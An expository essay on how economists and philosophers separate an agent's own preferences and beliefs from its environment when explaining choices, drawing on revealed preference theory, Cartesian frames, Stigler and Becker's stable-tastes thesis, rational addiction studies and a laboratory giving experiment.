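# Decomposing an agent's motives into contributions from the agent and from the environment

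## What is meant by an agent, an environment and a motive

What a person does depends on both the person and their situation. Decision theorists distinguish the two. The *agent* is a set of preferences and beliefs, together with a way of turning them into choices. The *environment* is everything outside the agent that is relevant to the choice, such as the options, their prices and consequences, and other people. A *motive* is the reason for which the agent makes a choice. Decomposing someone's motives means working out how much of their behaviour comes from them and how much from their situation. This is hard because an observer can often see only the behaviour.

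A woman who gives 600 dollars to a hospital gets the same receipt whether she gives because she feels for the patients, wants her name on the board in the lobby, or wants the tax deduction. She quite possibly has some mixture of these motives.

The economists Bénabou and Tirole, in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), put the difficulty into a formula. Their donor chooses an amount $a$. She places a value $v_a$ on each unit she contributes, for its own sake, and a value $v_y$ on material rewards. The reward per unit given is $y$, which can stand for tax relief. Giving costs her $C(a)$, and it also earns her a reputation, which matters more the more visible the gift. She goes on giving until the cost of one further unit, $C'(a)$, equals what that unit brings her:

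$$C'(a) = v_a + v_y\,y + r$$

where $r$ is the reputational return on the last unit. An onlooker who sees the gift, and even knows the cost function, learns the sum on the right and has to guess how it divides. Suppose the cost is $a^2/2$, so that $C'(a)$ is simply $a$, and count in hundreds of dollars. Then three quite different people (the numbers are invented) write the same cheque:

| Donor | Sympathy, $v_a$ | Tax relief, $v_y\,y$ | Reputation, $r$ | Gift |
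|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Second | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Third | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |

Economists would say that the gift does not *identify* the motive. To identify an unknown quantity is to show that the evidence fits only one value of it, or only values whose differences don't matter. The differences between these three donors do matter if the government is about to abolish the deduction.

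A different environment helps a little. If the gift is anonymous, the donor can't be seeking the neighbours' good opinion. But as Bénabou and Tirole point out, anonymous gifts earn the same deduction, and a donor may also want to think well of herself. Anonymous gifts are rare anyway, typically under 1 percent of the total. In one special case of Bénabou and Tirole's model, where there is no material reward and everyone cares equally about reputation, an onlooker can infer $v_a$ exactly from the amount given. So an act can reveal a motive, but only in the right environment and under an assumption about the other people in it.

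### The parts of a choice

A *menu* is the set of options open to an agent in one choice situation. A *preference* is a ranking of one option above, below or level with another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats it as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to somebody and compares two things. Suppose an agent can rank any two options in a finite list, and her rankings are transitive, so that if she ranks $x$ at least as high as $y$, and $y$ at least as high as $z$, she ranks $x$ at least as high as $z$. Then she has a *utility function*, which assigns higher numbers to options she prefers more.

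Utilities can be any numbers that put the options in the right order. Bread 3, banana 2, apple 1 represents the same preferences as bread 900, banana 2, apple 0. The banana's number only gives its place in the ranking, so it doesn't explain why someone prefers the banana to the apple. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a chapter on the foundations of economics, takes care to correct the mistake of thinking that people choose an option because it has more utility.

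Agents seldom know exactly what an option will lead to, so the theory also needs *beliefs*: probabilities $p(s)$ that the agent attaches to the possible states $s$ of the world. Write $o(x,s)$ for the outcome of option $x$ in state $s$, and $M$ for the menu. The agent then chooses the $x$ in $M$ with the largest value of

$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(o(x,s))$$

which is the average utility of the option's outcomes, weighted by how likely the agent thinks they are. (The utility numbers now have to carry more than order. Under some further conditions on preferences between gambles, only their zero point and unit remain arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.)

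The same chapter gives the example of Amy, who sees a lost dog. She thinks that if she approaches it, there is a 0.6 chance that she returns it to its owner, a 0.3 chance that it runs off, and a 0.1 chance that it bites her and runs off. If her utilities are 10 for returning it, 0 for its running off, −40 for a bite and 0 for walking past, then approaching is worth 6 − 4 = 2, and she approaches. If a bite were worth −80, approaching would be worth −2 and she would walk past. She would also walk past with the original utilities if she thought the chance of a bite was 0.2 and the chance of success 0.5, since approaching would then be worth 5 − 8 = −3. An onlooker who sees her walk past can't tell whether the reason is how much she dislikes being bitten or how likely she thinks a bite is.

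The symbols sort as follows.

| Symbol | Meaning | Side |
|---|---|---|
| $M$ | the menu | environment |
| $s$ | the actual state of the world | environment |
| $o$ | what each option leads to in each state | environment |
| $y$ | the donor's reward per unit given | environment |
| $p$ | beliefs about the state | agent |
| $u$ | utility function | agent |
| $v_a$, $v_y$ | the donor's concern for the cause and for material reward | agent |

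Prices belong to the environment because they change the menu. If bread becomes more expensive, the shopper can no longer afford some baskets of goods, but her ranking of the baskets stays the same. Beliefs are the most likely to cause confusion, because they belong to the agent but are about the environment, and they can be wrong. Romeo takes poison because he wrongly believes Juliet is dead. Eloping with her was on the menu, but he didn't know it. Inferring that he preferred death to elopement would mistake his false belief about the environment for a preference.

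### What a motive is not

A motive is easy to confuse with a preference. In everyday speech, we would say that Bonnie would prefer to go out with her friends but stays home because she promised to babysit. Economists, according to *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, would say that she preferred to stay home, because of the promise. In their usage, a preference combines all of a person's considerations, such as duty, affection and greed, into one ranking, so two people can have the same ranking but entirely different motives.

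Besides a person's overall ranking of the options, philosophers often consider partial preferences, which rank the same options in one respect at a time, such as which gift does more for patients or which looks better in the lobby. These are much closer to motives. Philosophers usually assume that the partial rankings, suitably weighted, add up to the total one. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Robert Nozick's view that reasons don't come with weights and that deciding partly consists of assigning them. If he is right, then before the donor decided there was no fact about how much of her motive was sympathy, and so no prior weights for an onlooker to find.

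An *incentive* is a feature of the environment. The tax deduction is available to every donor, including those who don't care about it. It becomes part of a donor's motive only through $v_y$, how much she values it, which the formula multiplies by $y$, the size of the deduction. If either is zero, the deduction doesn't motivate her, however large the other is. So even in the simplest model, one of the three motives depends jointly on the agent and the environment.

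A *cause of preference* is different from the *object* of the preference, which is what the agent ranks. Perhaps the woman gives because she grew up in a household that gave. Her upbringing may well explain her preferences, but she does not give for the sake of it. She ranks the hospital with her money against the hospital without it, and her childhood is not part of either option.

### Three ways of explaining a difference in behaviour

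If we leave reputation aside and keep the same cost function, the gift is $v_a + v_y\,y$. Ann has $v_a = 2$ and $v_y = 1$, and Ben has $v_a = 1$ and $v_y = 4$. The tax relief $y$ is either 1 or 2.

| | Relief of 1 | Relief of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 | 4 |
| Ben | 5 | 9 |

Along a row, the agent's preferences and way of forming beliefs stay fixed, so any difference in behaviour is due to the environment. For example, Ann gives more because relief went up. Down a column, the menu, the prices and the consequences stay fixed, so any difference is due to the agents. Comparing Ann at the lower relief with Ben at the higher one, 3 against 9, changes both the agent and the environment, so we can't tell from that comparison alone how much of the gap is due to Ben and how much to the relief. The other two cells don't give a unique split either, because the extra relief adds 1 to Ann's gift but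 4 to Ben's. There is *interaction* between agent and environment when the effect of changing the environment depends on which agent is in it.

The same choice of scheme arises for a single person over time. If Ann gives more this year than last, she may be the same agent in a new situation, or her preferences may have changed, in which case she counts as two agents for this purpose, one for each year. Some authors hold that underlying preferences are stable and only seem to change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects this view, citing among other evidence that what people want to eat varies with their blood sugar.

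### Preferences read off from choices

All of this assumes that someone knows the agent's preferences. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed inferring people's preferences from their behaviour, without referring to their mental states. A *revealed preference* is one that an observer ascribes to an agent from her choices alone. If she takes $x$ when she could have had $y$, she reveals that she ranks $x$ at least as high as $y$.

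This requires the agent's choices to be consistent. The *weak axiom of revealed preference* is the condition that an agent who chooses $x$ when $y$ is available never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available. If the agent may treat several options as equally good, the condition is that she never chooses $y$ while rejecting $x$ when it is available. Someone who takes tea when offered tea or coffee, but coffee when offered tea, coffee or juice, violates the axiom.

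Suppose an agent picks $x$ from the pair $x, y$ and $y$ from the pair $y, z$, and is then offered all three. The axiom rules out $y$, because she has already chosen $x$ over it, and rules out $z$, because she has already chosen $y$ over it. So she takes $x$ with $z$ available, and her revealed ranking is transitive. *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) states the general result that if an agent chooses from every possible menu of a finite set of options, her choices satisfy the axiom exactly when she always picks the top available option in a single preference ranking.

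That result is about rankings, and we can't learn the three donors' motives from it, even if they satisfy the axiom for the rest of their lives. Even the ranking depends on the observer describing the options as the agent sees them. Rubinstein and Salant imagine someone who receives the files of two job candidates, A and B, stacked alphabetically, and picks A. The observer concludes that A is the preferred candidate, but the chooser never reads the files and takes whichever is on top. If the pile is reversed, the chooser will pick B, and an observer who thinks of the options as candidates will see a violation of the weak axiom. If the observer instead describes the options as "top file" and "bottom file", the choices are consistent.

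There is a separate dispute about whether a preference is a state of mind that helps to cause choices or only a summary of those choices. But the files show that inferring a preference from behaviour requires a description, and that description includes the line between agent and environment.

### Where the agent stops

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) gives a compact way to draw the line between agent and environment. A Cartesian frame consists of a set $A$ of things the agent may do, a set $E$ of ways the environment may be, and a function that takes one member of each and returns a possible world. When the sets are small, the frame can be written as a table with a row for each member of $A$, a column for each member of $E$, and the resulting world in each cell.

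Return to the donor, and let her have either 1,000 dollars or 200. She may give 100 of it, and if there is a deduction she gets 40 back. Describe each world simply by how much money she ends up with. One frame counts her wealth as part of her:

| | Deduction | No deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Rich, gives | 940 | 900 |
| Rich, keeps | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Poor, gives | 140 | 100 |
| Poor, keeps | 200 | 200 |

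Another counts it as part of her circumstances:

| | Rich, deduction | Rich, no deduction | Poor, deduction | Poor, no deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives | 940 | 900 | 140 | 100 |
| Keeps | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |

The eight entries and the arithmetic behind them are unchanged, and only the boundary between agent and environment has moved. Garrabrant and colleagues call moving a factor from the agent into the environment *externalizing*, and moving one from the environment into the agent *internalizing*.

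Moving the donor's wealth from the agent to the environment changes what she can ensure. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant's online essay of 2020, calls an outcome *ensurable* if every entry in some row of the table has that outcome, so that the agent can bring it about whatever the environment does. In the first table the donor can ensure that she ends up with at least 900 dollars, by being rich. In the second she can't, because both rows include entries where she is poor. The first table suits a description of her whole working life, over which she has some say in how much she saves, while the second suits the evening the hospital's letter arrives, when she can no longer change how much she has saved.

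Skill and habit can also be treated as part of either the agent or the environment. We can say that a trained pianist differs from a beginner as a person, or that she needs fewer hours of practice to play a sonata decently. If a man has drunk coffee every morning for ten years, we can say that he has acquired a taste for it, or that his tastes are unchanged but his accumulated past consumption, which some economists call "consumption capital", makes today's cup worth more to him. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, the donor's joy in giving can likewise enter as something she values or, equivalently, as a lower personal cost of giving.

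The formalism does not determine which placement is right. The 2020 essay says that a frame is one way of dividing up the world, that many frames fit the same set of possible worlds, and that utilities and facts about what the agent actually does would have to be added later. This matters for the three schemes because each depends on something staying fixed. A rich donor and a poor donor are different agents in the first table but the same agent in two environments in the second.

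## Explaining behaviour by a fixed agent in a changing environment

When Ann gives more to the hospital because the tax relief has gone up, we don't need to suppose that she has changed. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker thought they could explain nearly all differences in behaviour this way. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* ("there is no disputing about tastes", 1977), they proposed that tastes don't change capriciously and don't differ much between people. They say we don't argue about tastes for the same reason that we don't argue about the Rocky Mountains, which are the same for everyone and will still be there next year. Most people take the saying to mean instead that tastes are too personal to argue over. On Stigler and Becker's view, if two people behave differently, or one person behaves differently from last year, an economist should look for a difference in prices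 or incomes.

Stigler and Becker treat tastes as fixed because explaining behaviour by a change in tastes ends the inquiry. If an economist explains a fall in beef-eating by saying that people like beef less, she can only hand the problem to whoever studies tastes, such as psychologists or anthropologists. The explanation is also too easy, since she could have explained a rise by saying that people like beef more. If she rules out changes in taste, she has to keep looking, and she may find that chicken has become cheaper.

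Stigler and Becker admit that they can't prove their thesis directly, and they ask readers to judge it by how useful its explanations are. This makes it a policy for research as much as a claim about people, and it could be a good policy even if tastes quite often change. (Serge-Christophe Kolm and John Harsanyi made the related claim that, at the deepest level, everyone has the same preferences.)

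### Households as producers

Ordinary prices and incomes won't be enough. Two neighbours with the same salary can buy the same concert tickets at the same price, and one goes every week while the other never goes. So Stigler and Becker widen the idea of a price. In their model, people don't value market goods for their own sake. They value what they make out of them, such as the enjoyment of music, and Stigler and Becker call these products *commodities*. A household chooses so as to maximise

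$$U(Z_1,\dots,Z_m), \qquad Z_i = f_i(X_i, t_i, S, Y_i)$$

where $Z_i$ is the amount of commodity $i$, $X_i$ the market goods that go into it, $t_i$ the time, $S$ the household's skills and other human capital, and $Y_i$ everything else. The utility function $U$ stays fixed, so every difference in behaviour has to come from the inputs, their prices or the household's resources.

People can't buy the enjoyment of music directly, but it still costs something to produce. Its *shadow price* is the cost of making one more unit of it, including the cost of the time. Suppose a concert ticket costs 40 dollars, the concert lasts three hours, and a listener could have earned 30 dollars an hour. The evening costs her 130 dollars. If she gets two units of enjoyment from it, she pays 65 dollars a unit. Her neighbour, who can't follow the music and gets half a unit from the same evening, pays 260 dollars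 a unit. They may care equally about enjoying music, but it is four times as expensive for him. Stigler and Becker also include the value of time in income, which they define as the most money a household could have if it used its time and other resources to earn as much as possible.

### Music and heroin

The economist Alfred Marshall had observed that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Marshall treated this as a change in the man. Stigler and Becker keep his tastes fixed and change his skill. Write $M_j$ for the music appreciation he produces at age $j$, $t_j$ for the time he spends on it, $S_j$ for his musical skill and $E_j$ for his education:

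$$M_j = M(t_j, S_j), \qquad S_j = h(M_{j-1}, M_{j-2}, \dots, E_j)$$

The skill $S_j$ is his *consumption capital*. Listening today adds to it, and with more of it he gets more out of each hour tomorrow. The shadow price of appreciation is then

$$\pi_j = \frac{w}{MP_j} - A_j$$

Here $w$ is his hourly wage, $MP_j$ is the extra appreciation he would get from one more hour, and $A_j$ is the value of the future hours he saves because today's listening trains him. As his skill grows, $MP_j$ grows and the first term falls. The training term $A_j$ shrinks as he ages, because he has fewer years left to use the skill, but it shrinks slowly at first. So while he is young, the price of appreciation falls and he consumes more of it. Later he may let his skill decline, and the price may rise again.

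This doesn't mean that he spends more hours listening. A simplified version shows why. Leave out the training term, let appreciation be skill times hours, and suppose that his demand has a constant elasticity $\varepsilon$, so that a 1 percent rise in the price of appreciation reduces the amount he wants by about $\varepsilon$ percent. Then the price is $w/S$, and for some constant $k$,

$$M = k\left(\frac{w}{S}\right)^{-\varepsilon}, \qquad t = \frac{M}{S} = k\,w^{-\varepsilon}S^{\varepsilon-1}$$

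More skill leads him to spend more hours on music only if $\varepsilon$ is greater than 1. If it is less than 1, he has had enough music sooner and spends the rest of the evening on something else.

Heroin works the other way, with euphoria as the commodity and heroin as the input. Past euphoria uses up the capital, so the same dose now produces less, and the cost of euphoria today includes making it more expensive tomorrow. As euphoria gets more expensive, the user consumes less of it, but whether he uses less heroin again depends on the elasticity. The formula for hours applies, with heroin in place of time and its price in place of the wage.

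| | Elasticity of ½ | Elasticity of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Musical skill doubles | Appreciation up 41%, hours down 29% | Appreciation ×4, hours ×2 |
| Euphoric capital halves | Euphoria down 29%, heroin up 41% | Euphoria down 75%, heroin down 50% |

A heroin addict takes more of the drug and gets less from it. Stigler and Becker argue that use grows with exposure because demand was already insensitive to price, whereas the usual view is that addiction causes this insensitivity. They conclude that taxing a harmfully addictive good, or imprisoning its dealers, mostly makes addicts pay more and reduces their use only a little.

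They also conclude that a user who correctly foresaw the consequences is better off than if someone had stopped him. Jacobs (2016), in *Accounting for Changing Tastes*, reports that Gordon Winston, Thomas Schelling and George Akerlof all objected that some addicts check themselves into clinics and seem to be at war with themselves. Becker replied that an addict can regret a gamble that was reasonable when he took it, since he didn't know how addictive he would find the drug. This reply accounts for regret, but it accounts less well for someone who takes the drug while wishing that somebody would stop him.

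Stigler and Becker use the same reasoning to explain why young people change their behaviour more than old people when, say, a country develops. Old people have spent decades acquiring skills that suit the earlier environment, and they have fewer years left to benefit from new ones. They could therefore have exactly the same preferences as young people and still change less. The usual explanation is instead that young people are more flexible.

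### Testing for one fixed preference

A simpler test ignores skill and asks whether a single ranking of market goods could explain what someone buys at different prices. It applies the weak axiom of revealed preference to budgets. A shopper who buys basket $q^a$ at prices $p^a$ reveals that she prefers it to any other basket $q^b$ that would have cost no more, that is, whenever

$$p^a\cdot q^a \ge p^a\cdot q^b$$

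A shopper buys four units of the first good and one of the second, written (4,1), when the prices are 2 and 1. She buys (1,4) when the prices are 1 and 2.

| | Cost of (4,1) | Cost of (1,4) |
|---|---|---|
| Prices (2,1) | 9 (she buys it) | 6 |
| Prices (1,2) | 6 | 9 (she buys it) |

On each visit she spends 9 and turns down a basket that would have cost 6. Her choices therefore reveal that she prefers (4,1) to (1,4) on one visit and the reverse on the other. No fixed ranking of the baskets can produce both choices if she always prefers more of both goods to less. Her tastes may have changed between the visits, or she may like to be seen with whatever is more expensive.

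With more than two purchases, we also have to rule out loops, in which she prefers $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$ and $c$ to $a$. The *strong axiom* rules them out. If a record of purchases satisfies it, some well-behaved utility function would have produced every purchase in the record. Sydney Afriat in the 1960s and Hal Varian in the 1980s developed this approach into a practical test. With this test, the economist doesn't have to guess a formula for the utility function, so she can't mistake a bad guess for a change in tastes.

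Many people in the meat industry believed that health concerns had turned consumers against red meat. *Accounting for Changes in Tastes* (Chalfant and Alston, 1987) tested this belief using Australian figures for beef, chicken, lamb, mutton and pork over 72 quarters from 1967 to 1984. It treated the average Australian as one consumer and calculated what each quarter's basket would have cost at every other quarter's prices. Only two pairs of quarters violated the weak axiom of revealed preference, both by tiny amounts. In one pair, the rejected baskets would have been 0.007 percent and 0.08 percent cheaper. Small corrections to the mutton figures for two quarters removed both violations. American data for 1947 to 1983 contained no violations. Beef had become more expensive and chicken cheaper, and changes in prices and spending were enough to explain what people ate.

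But this test is easy to pass. Someone with 5 dollars buys five apples at a dollar each. The next year she has 10 dollars and buys ten pears, also at a dollar each. Her tastes may have changed completely, but she passes, because she couldn't have afforded ten pears the year before. When incomes grow steadily, most comparisons are like this. The American data contain 666 pairs of years, and consumers could have afforded the later year's basket in the earlier year in only 73 of them. The Australian data provide a stricter test, with 1,088 such pairs out of 2,556. Chalfant and Alston also scaled the quantities to remove the growth in spending, assuming that people who spend more buy proportionately more of every meat, and the data still passed.

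Jacobs reports that researchers have found substantial rates of violation in laboratory experiments, which avoid the problem of growing incomes. But even these violations are ambiguous, because we can only test stable preferences and rational choice together. The shopper who fails the test may have switched from one consistent ranking to another, or may have had no consistent ranking at all.

### Taste under another name

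The shopper who bought (4,1) and then (1,4) is not a counterexample to Stigler and Becker, since what they hold fixed is her preferences over commodities. Suppose her utility is always $\sqrt{Z_1}+\sqrt{Z_2}$, and she makes each commodity by multiplying the amount of the good she buys, $x_i$, by her skill in using it. On the first visit her skills are 16 and 1. Since $\sqrt{16x_1}=4\sqrt{x_1}$, she maximises

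$$4\sqrt{x_1}+\sqrt{x_2} \quad\text{subject to}\quad 2x_1+x_2=9$$

At the best basket, the ratio of marginal utilities equals the price ratio, so $4\sqrt{x_2}/\sqrt{x_1}=2$. This gives $x_1=4x_2$, and she buys (4,1). If her skills are 1 and 16 on the second visit, she buys (1,4), though her tastes have not changed.

However, $4\sqrt{x_1}+\sqrt{x_2}$ also describes a shopper whose skills never change but who currently puts four times as much weight on the first good. On that description, her tastes did change between visits. Both descriptions imply the same purchases at any prices, so her purchases aren't evidence for one over the other.

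This is the main objection to Stigler and Becker's proposal. Tyler Cowen, whom Jacobs quotes, sees little difference between claiming that listening to music makes it more relaxing and claiming that listening changes the taste for music. Joel Sobel complains that the modeller can freely choose the levels of human capital, the production functions and even the commodities. The journal's editor had seen the problem before the article came out, and in a letter of April 1976, printed in Freedman (2016), gave the article the subtitle "There's no arguing over differences in the household production functions."

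One version of the objection is that consumption capital is inside the agent. A listener can't sell her ear for music or lend it to her neighbour, so it seems odd to count it as part of her environment. But we can draw the line between agent and environment in different places, as we did with the donor's wealth. The test for counting skill as part of the environment is whether doing so helps us predict what she will do.

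Stigler and Becker concede that they have partly translated unstable tastes into the household's production functions. They say the advantage is that prices are subject to a law (people buy less of something when it becomes more expensive), whereas tastes can change in any direction. But applying this law to a shadow price requires knowing which way the price has moved, and for that we need the rule for how capital accumulates. If using the first good builds skill, the shopper's skill with it shouldn't drop from 16 to 1 just after she has bought four units. To maintain that her tastes are fixed, we would have to explain how she lost that skill, an explanation we wouldn't need if we said that her tastes had changed.

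In a footnote, Stigler and Becker suggest telling beneficial from harmful addictions by measuring how demand responds to price. The formula for hours implies that if use grows with exposure, capital must be growing when the elasticity is above 1, which they call a beneficial addiction, and shrinking when it is below 1, which they call a harmful one. But neither result could refute the model, because each counts as a kind of addiction. To test it, we would need to know independently whether capital is growing or shrinking, as we perhaps do when a regular user gets less from the same dose. In his letter, the editor similarly complained that the sections on addiction, habits and fads didn't appear to yield refutable hypotheses.

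Stigler and Becker insist that their account of advertising is "more than a simple change in language". Suppose a household gets $g(A)$ units of a commodity such as prestige from each unit of a product, where $A$ is the amount of advertising. If the product costs $p_x$, the shadow price of prestige is $p_x/g(A)$. An advertisement that raises $g$ makes prestige cheaper, so people buy more of the product even though their tastes haven't changed. This model gives a firm a reason to advertise even in a perfectly competitive market, where the standard theory gives it none because customers already know everything. That reason can be stronger the more competitive the market for the commodity is, provided that competition doesn't make it harder for the firm to set its product apart.

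That is a difference in prediction. But $g$ measures how much prestige people think they are getting, and Stigler and Becker allow them to be wrong. Beliefs are part of the agent, so in this case the agent changes even though its tastes stay fixed.

### Cigarettes and milk

Becker later worked on a version that evidence could disprove. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy take rationality to mean a consistent plan to maximise utility over time. A smoker who plans in this way knows that smoking this year will make her want to smoke more next year, so if she expects a tax rise next year, she cuts down now. A myopic smoker, who ignores the future, doesn't cut down until the tax rises.

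Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1990), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, looked for this difference in American cigarette sales from 1955 to 1985. They had 1,516 observations, each giving one state's sales per person in one year. State taxes differed widely and changed over time, which gave them variation in price to work with, and they corrected for people smuggling cigarettes in from cheaper states. Their basic equation was

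$$C_t = \theta C_{t-1} + \beta\theta C_{t+1} + \theta_1 P_t + \text{other influences}$$

where $C_t$ is consumption in year $t$, $P_t$ is the price, and $\beta$ is the weight that smokers give to next year compared with this year. If cigarettes are addictive, $\theta$ is positive. If smokers are myopic, the term in $C_{t+1}$ disappears.

| A 10 percent price rise | Fall in consumption |
|---|---|
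| Permanent, short run | 4% |
| Permanent, long run | 7.5% |
| For one year, in that year | 3% |
| For one year, in the year before | 0.7% |
| For one year, in the year after | 1.5% |

The 0.7 percent figure is striking because it means that people smoked less before the price went up. Becker and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that smokers are myopic. In the published version, *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction* (1994), the long-run response to price was still almost twice the short-run one, so a tax rise brings in considerably less extra revenue in the long run than at first.

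Some of the results fit the theory badly. The estimates imply that $\beta$ is between 0.31 and 0.64, so smokers care about next year only a third to two thirds as much as they do about this year. Becker and colleagues call this implausibly low and suggest that smokers couldn't fully foresee prices, which would weaken the measured effect of the future. Stigler and Becker had thought that stable preferences imply no discounting of the future at all. In a more general version of the model, future prices had essentially no effect on current consumption, although the data were still evidence against myopia.

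Even perfect results would show only that smokers look ahead, not that their tastes are fixed. Jacobs cites a proof by Frans Spinnewyn that Stigler and Becker's approach is equivalent to a model of rational habit formation, in which past consumption changes what people want and they take this into account. We can turn one model into the other by redefining prices and initial wealth. The smoking data could therefore favour both models over myopia, but couldn't distinguish between them.

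Becker and colleagues knew that if some unmeasured influence on smoking, such as local attitudes, persists from year to year, then past and future consumption will seem to affect current consumption even when they don't. Suppose that nobody looks ahead, and that consumption departs from its average by 0.9 times last year's departure plus a random shock. The best linear estimate of one year's departure, based on the departures in the years before and after, still gives each a weight of $0.9/(1+0.9^2)$, or about 0.5, because departures persist. To avoid this problem, Becker and colleagues used past and future prices to predict past and future consumption, and put the predictions into the equation instead. Their method works if prices don't respond to the unmeasured influences, but they admitted that taxes might, since a state where people dislike smoking may tax it more.

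In 2004, Auld and Grootendorst, in *An empirical analysis of milk addiction*, applied the same method to annual national data for Canada on goods that nobody thinks are addictive. Milk, eggs and oranges all looked rationally addictive, and milk looked more addictive than cigarettes. Auld and Grootendorst then simulated data to find out when the method goes wrong. False positives were likely if consumption was highly persistent, or if even a small part of the variation in prices was a response to demand. Some common ways of choosing the predictors, and some common restrictions on the equation, also made false positives likely. They concluded that it is often impossible to distinguish rational addiction from mere persistence using data of this kind.

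This makes the cigarette results much weaker evidence than they seemed, but it doesn't show that smokers are myopic. Dragone and Raggi (2020), in *Solving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, tried to rescue the theory with a different equation. They left out next year's consumption and asked whether next year's price affects this year's consumption. In their simulations, this equation didn't falsely indicate addiction. They then went back to the Canadian data.

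| | Effect of last year's consumption | Effect of next year's price (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 0.879 | −0.140 (0.015) |
| Milk | 0.772 | 0.285 (0.169) |
| Eggs | 0.832 | 0.021 (0.050) |
| Oranges | 0.751 | 0.136 (0.120) |

Consumption of all four goods is persistent, but the effect of next year's price is distinguishable from zero only for cigarettes. This is better evidence that smokers look ahead, though it comes from a single national series that begins in 1968. The milk estimate is too imprecise to be much evidence that milk drinkers don't look ahead. Dragone and Raggi note that smokers who can't stick to their plans may still react to a tax they expect, so this evidence doesn't establish the consistent planning that Becker and Murphy's theory requires.

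## Explaining behaviour by different agents in the same environment

If two agents face the same menu in the same conditions but choose differently, as Ann and Ben do when they give to the hospital with the same tax relief, the agents differ in some way. It is hard to establish that the conditions are the same.

### What has to be the same

Suppose two neighbours, Dora and Emil, get the same leaflet offering flood insurance for 300 dollars a year. Dora buys it and Emil doesn't. Emil may be more relaxed about floods, but there are other possible explanations. He may already have cover through his mortgage, so his options differ from hers. The insurer may have quoted him a higher price when he rang. He may have too little money to spare 300 dollars, or enough to rebuild the ground floor easily. He may not have seen the flood map that Dora received. Or he may expect the insurer to find a reason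 not to pay, so the policy looked worse to him than it did to her. To compare their tastes, we have to match their options, prices, wealth, information, and beliefs about what will happen if they buy.

Their beliefs about what will happen are the hardest of these to match, because we can't observe them. Suppose each agent buys the policy if $pL$ is more than 300 dollars, where $p$ is the probability they assign to a flood this year and $L$ is the financial loss that would be as bad for them as the flood. The numbers below are invented.

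| | Chance of a flood, $p$ | Badness of a flood, $L$ | $pL$ | Buys? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emil | 1% | 20,000 | 200 | No |
| Dora, if she is more pessimistic | 2% | 20,000 | 400 | Yes |
| Dora, if she minds floods more | 1% | 40,000 | 400 | Yes |

An onlooker who assumes that everyone on the street accepts the official estimate of 1 percent will conclude that Dora minds floods more than Emil does. If Dora thinks a flood is more likely than that, the onlooker has mistaken a difference in belief for a difference in taste. The two neighbours differ either way, because beliefs also belong to the agent. But if Dora holds her belief only because of the map, Emil would probably buy the policy too if someone showed him the map, and the difference between them began as a difference in their environments.

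### Sharing money at different prices

Researchers can match much more of the environment in a laboratory. In *Giving According to GARP*, the economists Andreoni and Miller (2002) asked 176 students from economics courses to divide tokens between themselves and another, anonymous student. A token was often worth a different number of points to the student who kept it than to the student who received it, and each point was worth 10 cents. For example, a student might have 60 tokens that were worth 1 point each if she kept them and 2 if she passed them on. Giving was then cheap, since the other student gained 2 points for every 1 she gave up. Students in the first four sessions made eight such decisions, and those in the fifth made eleven. The experimenters then picked one decision at random and carried it out, so every decision might count.

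Andreoni and Miller tested for fixed preferences using the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), a version of the strong axiom that allows for ties. They treated money for oneself and money for the other student as two goods with different prices. Of the 176 students, 158 passed outright, and another 14 would have passed after an arbitrarily small change in their choices. Three, or 1.7 percent, had contradictions so large that removing them would have meant relaxing their budgets by more than 5 percent, the conventional threshold. So over 98 percent of the students chose exactly or very nearly as if they had one stable ranking of the possible divisions. This test was much harder to pass than the ones on national meat consumption. When Andreoni and Miller simulated people choosing at random, 78 percent failed with eight decisions and 95 percent with eleven.

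The students' rankings differed widely. Some students were perfectly selfish, some always equalised the two payoffs, and some maximised the total by giving every token to whoever would get more points for it.

| Preference | Maximises | Keeps, of 60 tokens worth 2 kept or 1 passed | Keeps, of 60 tokens worth 1 kept or 2 passed | Exact fit | Exact or nearest fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Own payoff | 60 | 60 | 22.7% | 47.2% |
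| Equalising | The smaller payoff | 20 | 40 | 14.2% | 30.4% |
| Total-maximising | The sum of payoffs | 60 | 0 | 6.2% | 22.4% |

When tokens are worth more to the person who keeps them than to the person who receives them, a selfish student and one who wants to maximise the total payoff both keep everything. Observing two agents in the same environment can therefore hide a difference in their motives. Andreoni and Miller had to vary how much the tokens were worth to each person to find this difference.

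The last column makes the three types look tidier than they are. Only 43 percent of the students fitted a type exactly, and Andreoni and Miller assigned the rest to whichever type was nearest. They also estimated a utility function for each group of inexact fits. Their estimates imply that these students would keep the following shares of their tokens, where the price of giving is how many points a student gives up for the other to gain one:

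| | Price of ⅓ | Price of 1 | Price of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest to selfish | 77% | 95% | 99% |
| Nearest to equalising | 68% | 62% | 55% |
| Nearest to total-maximising | 22% | 72% | 96% |

Even the nearly selfish students give away almost a quarter of their tokens when giving is cheap. Unlike the other students, who give more when giving is cheap, the nearly equalising ones keep more, because the other student then needs fewer tokens to catch up. Because of this interaction between agent and environment, we can't say how much more generous one group is than another without specifying the price of giving.

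Everyone had the same tokens, prices and instructions, so these can't explain why one student kept 60 tokens and another kept none. Each student also made at least eight decisions that mostly fitted a single ranking, so we can't easily attribute the differences to passing whims. We could conclude much less about Dora and Emil.

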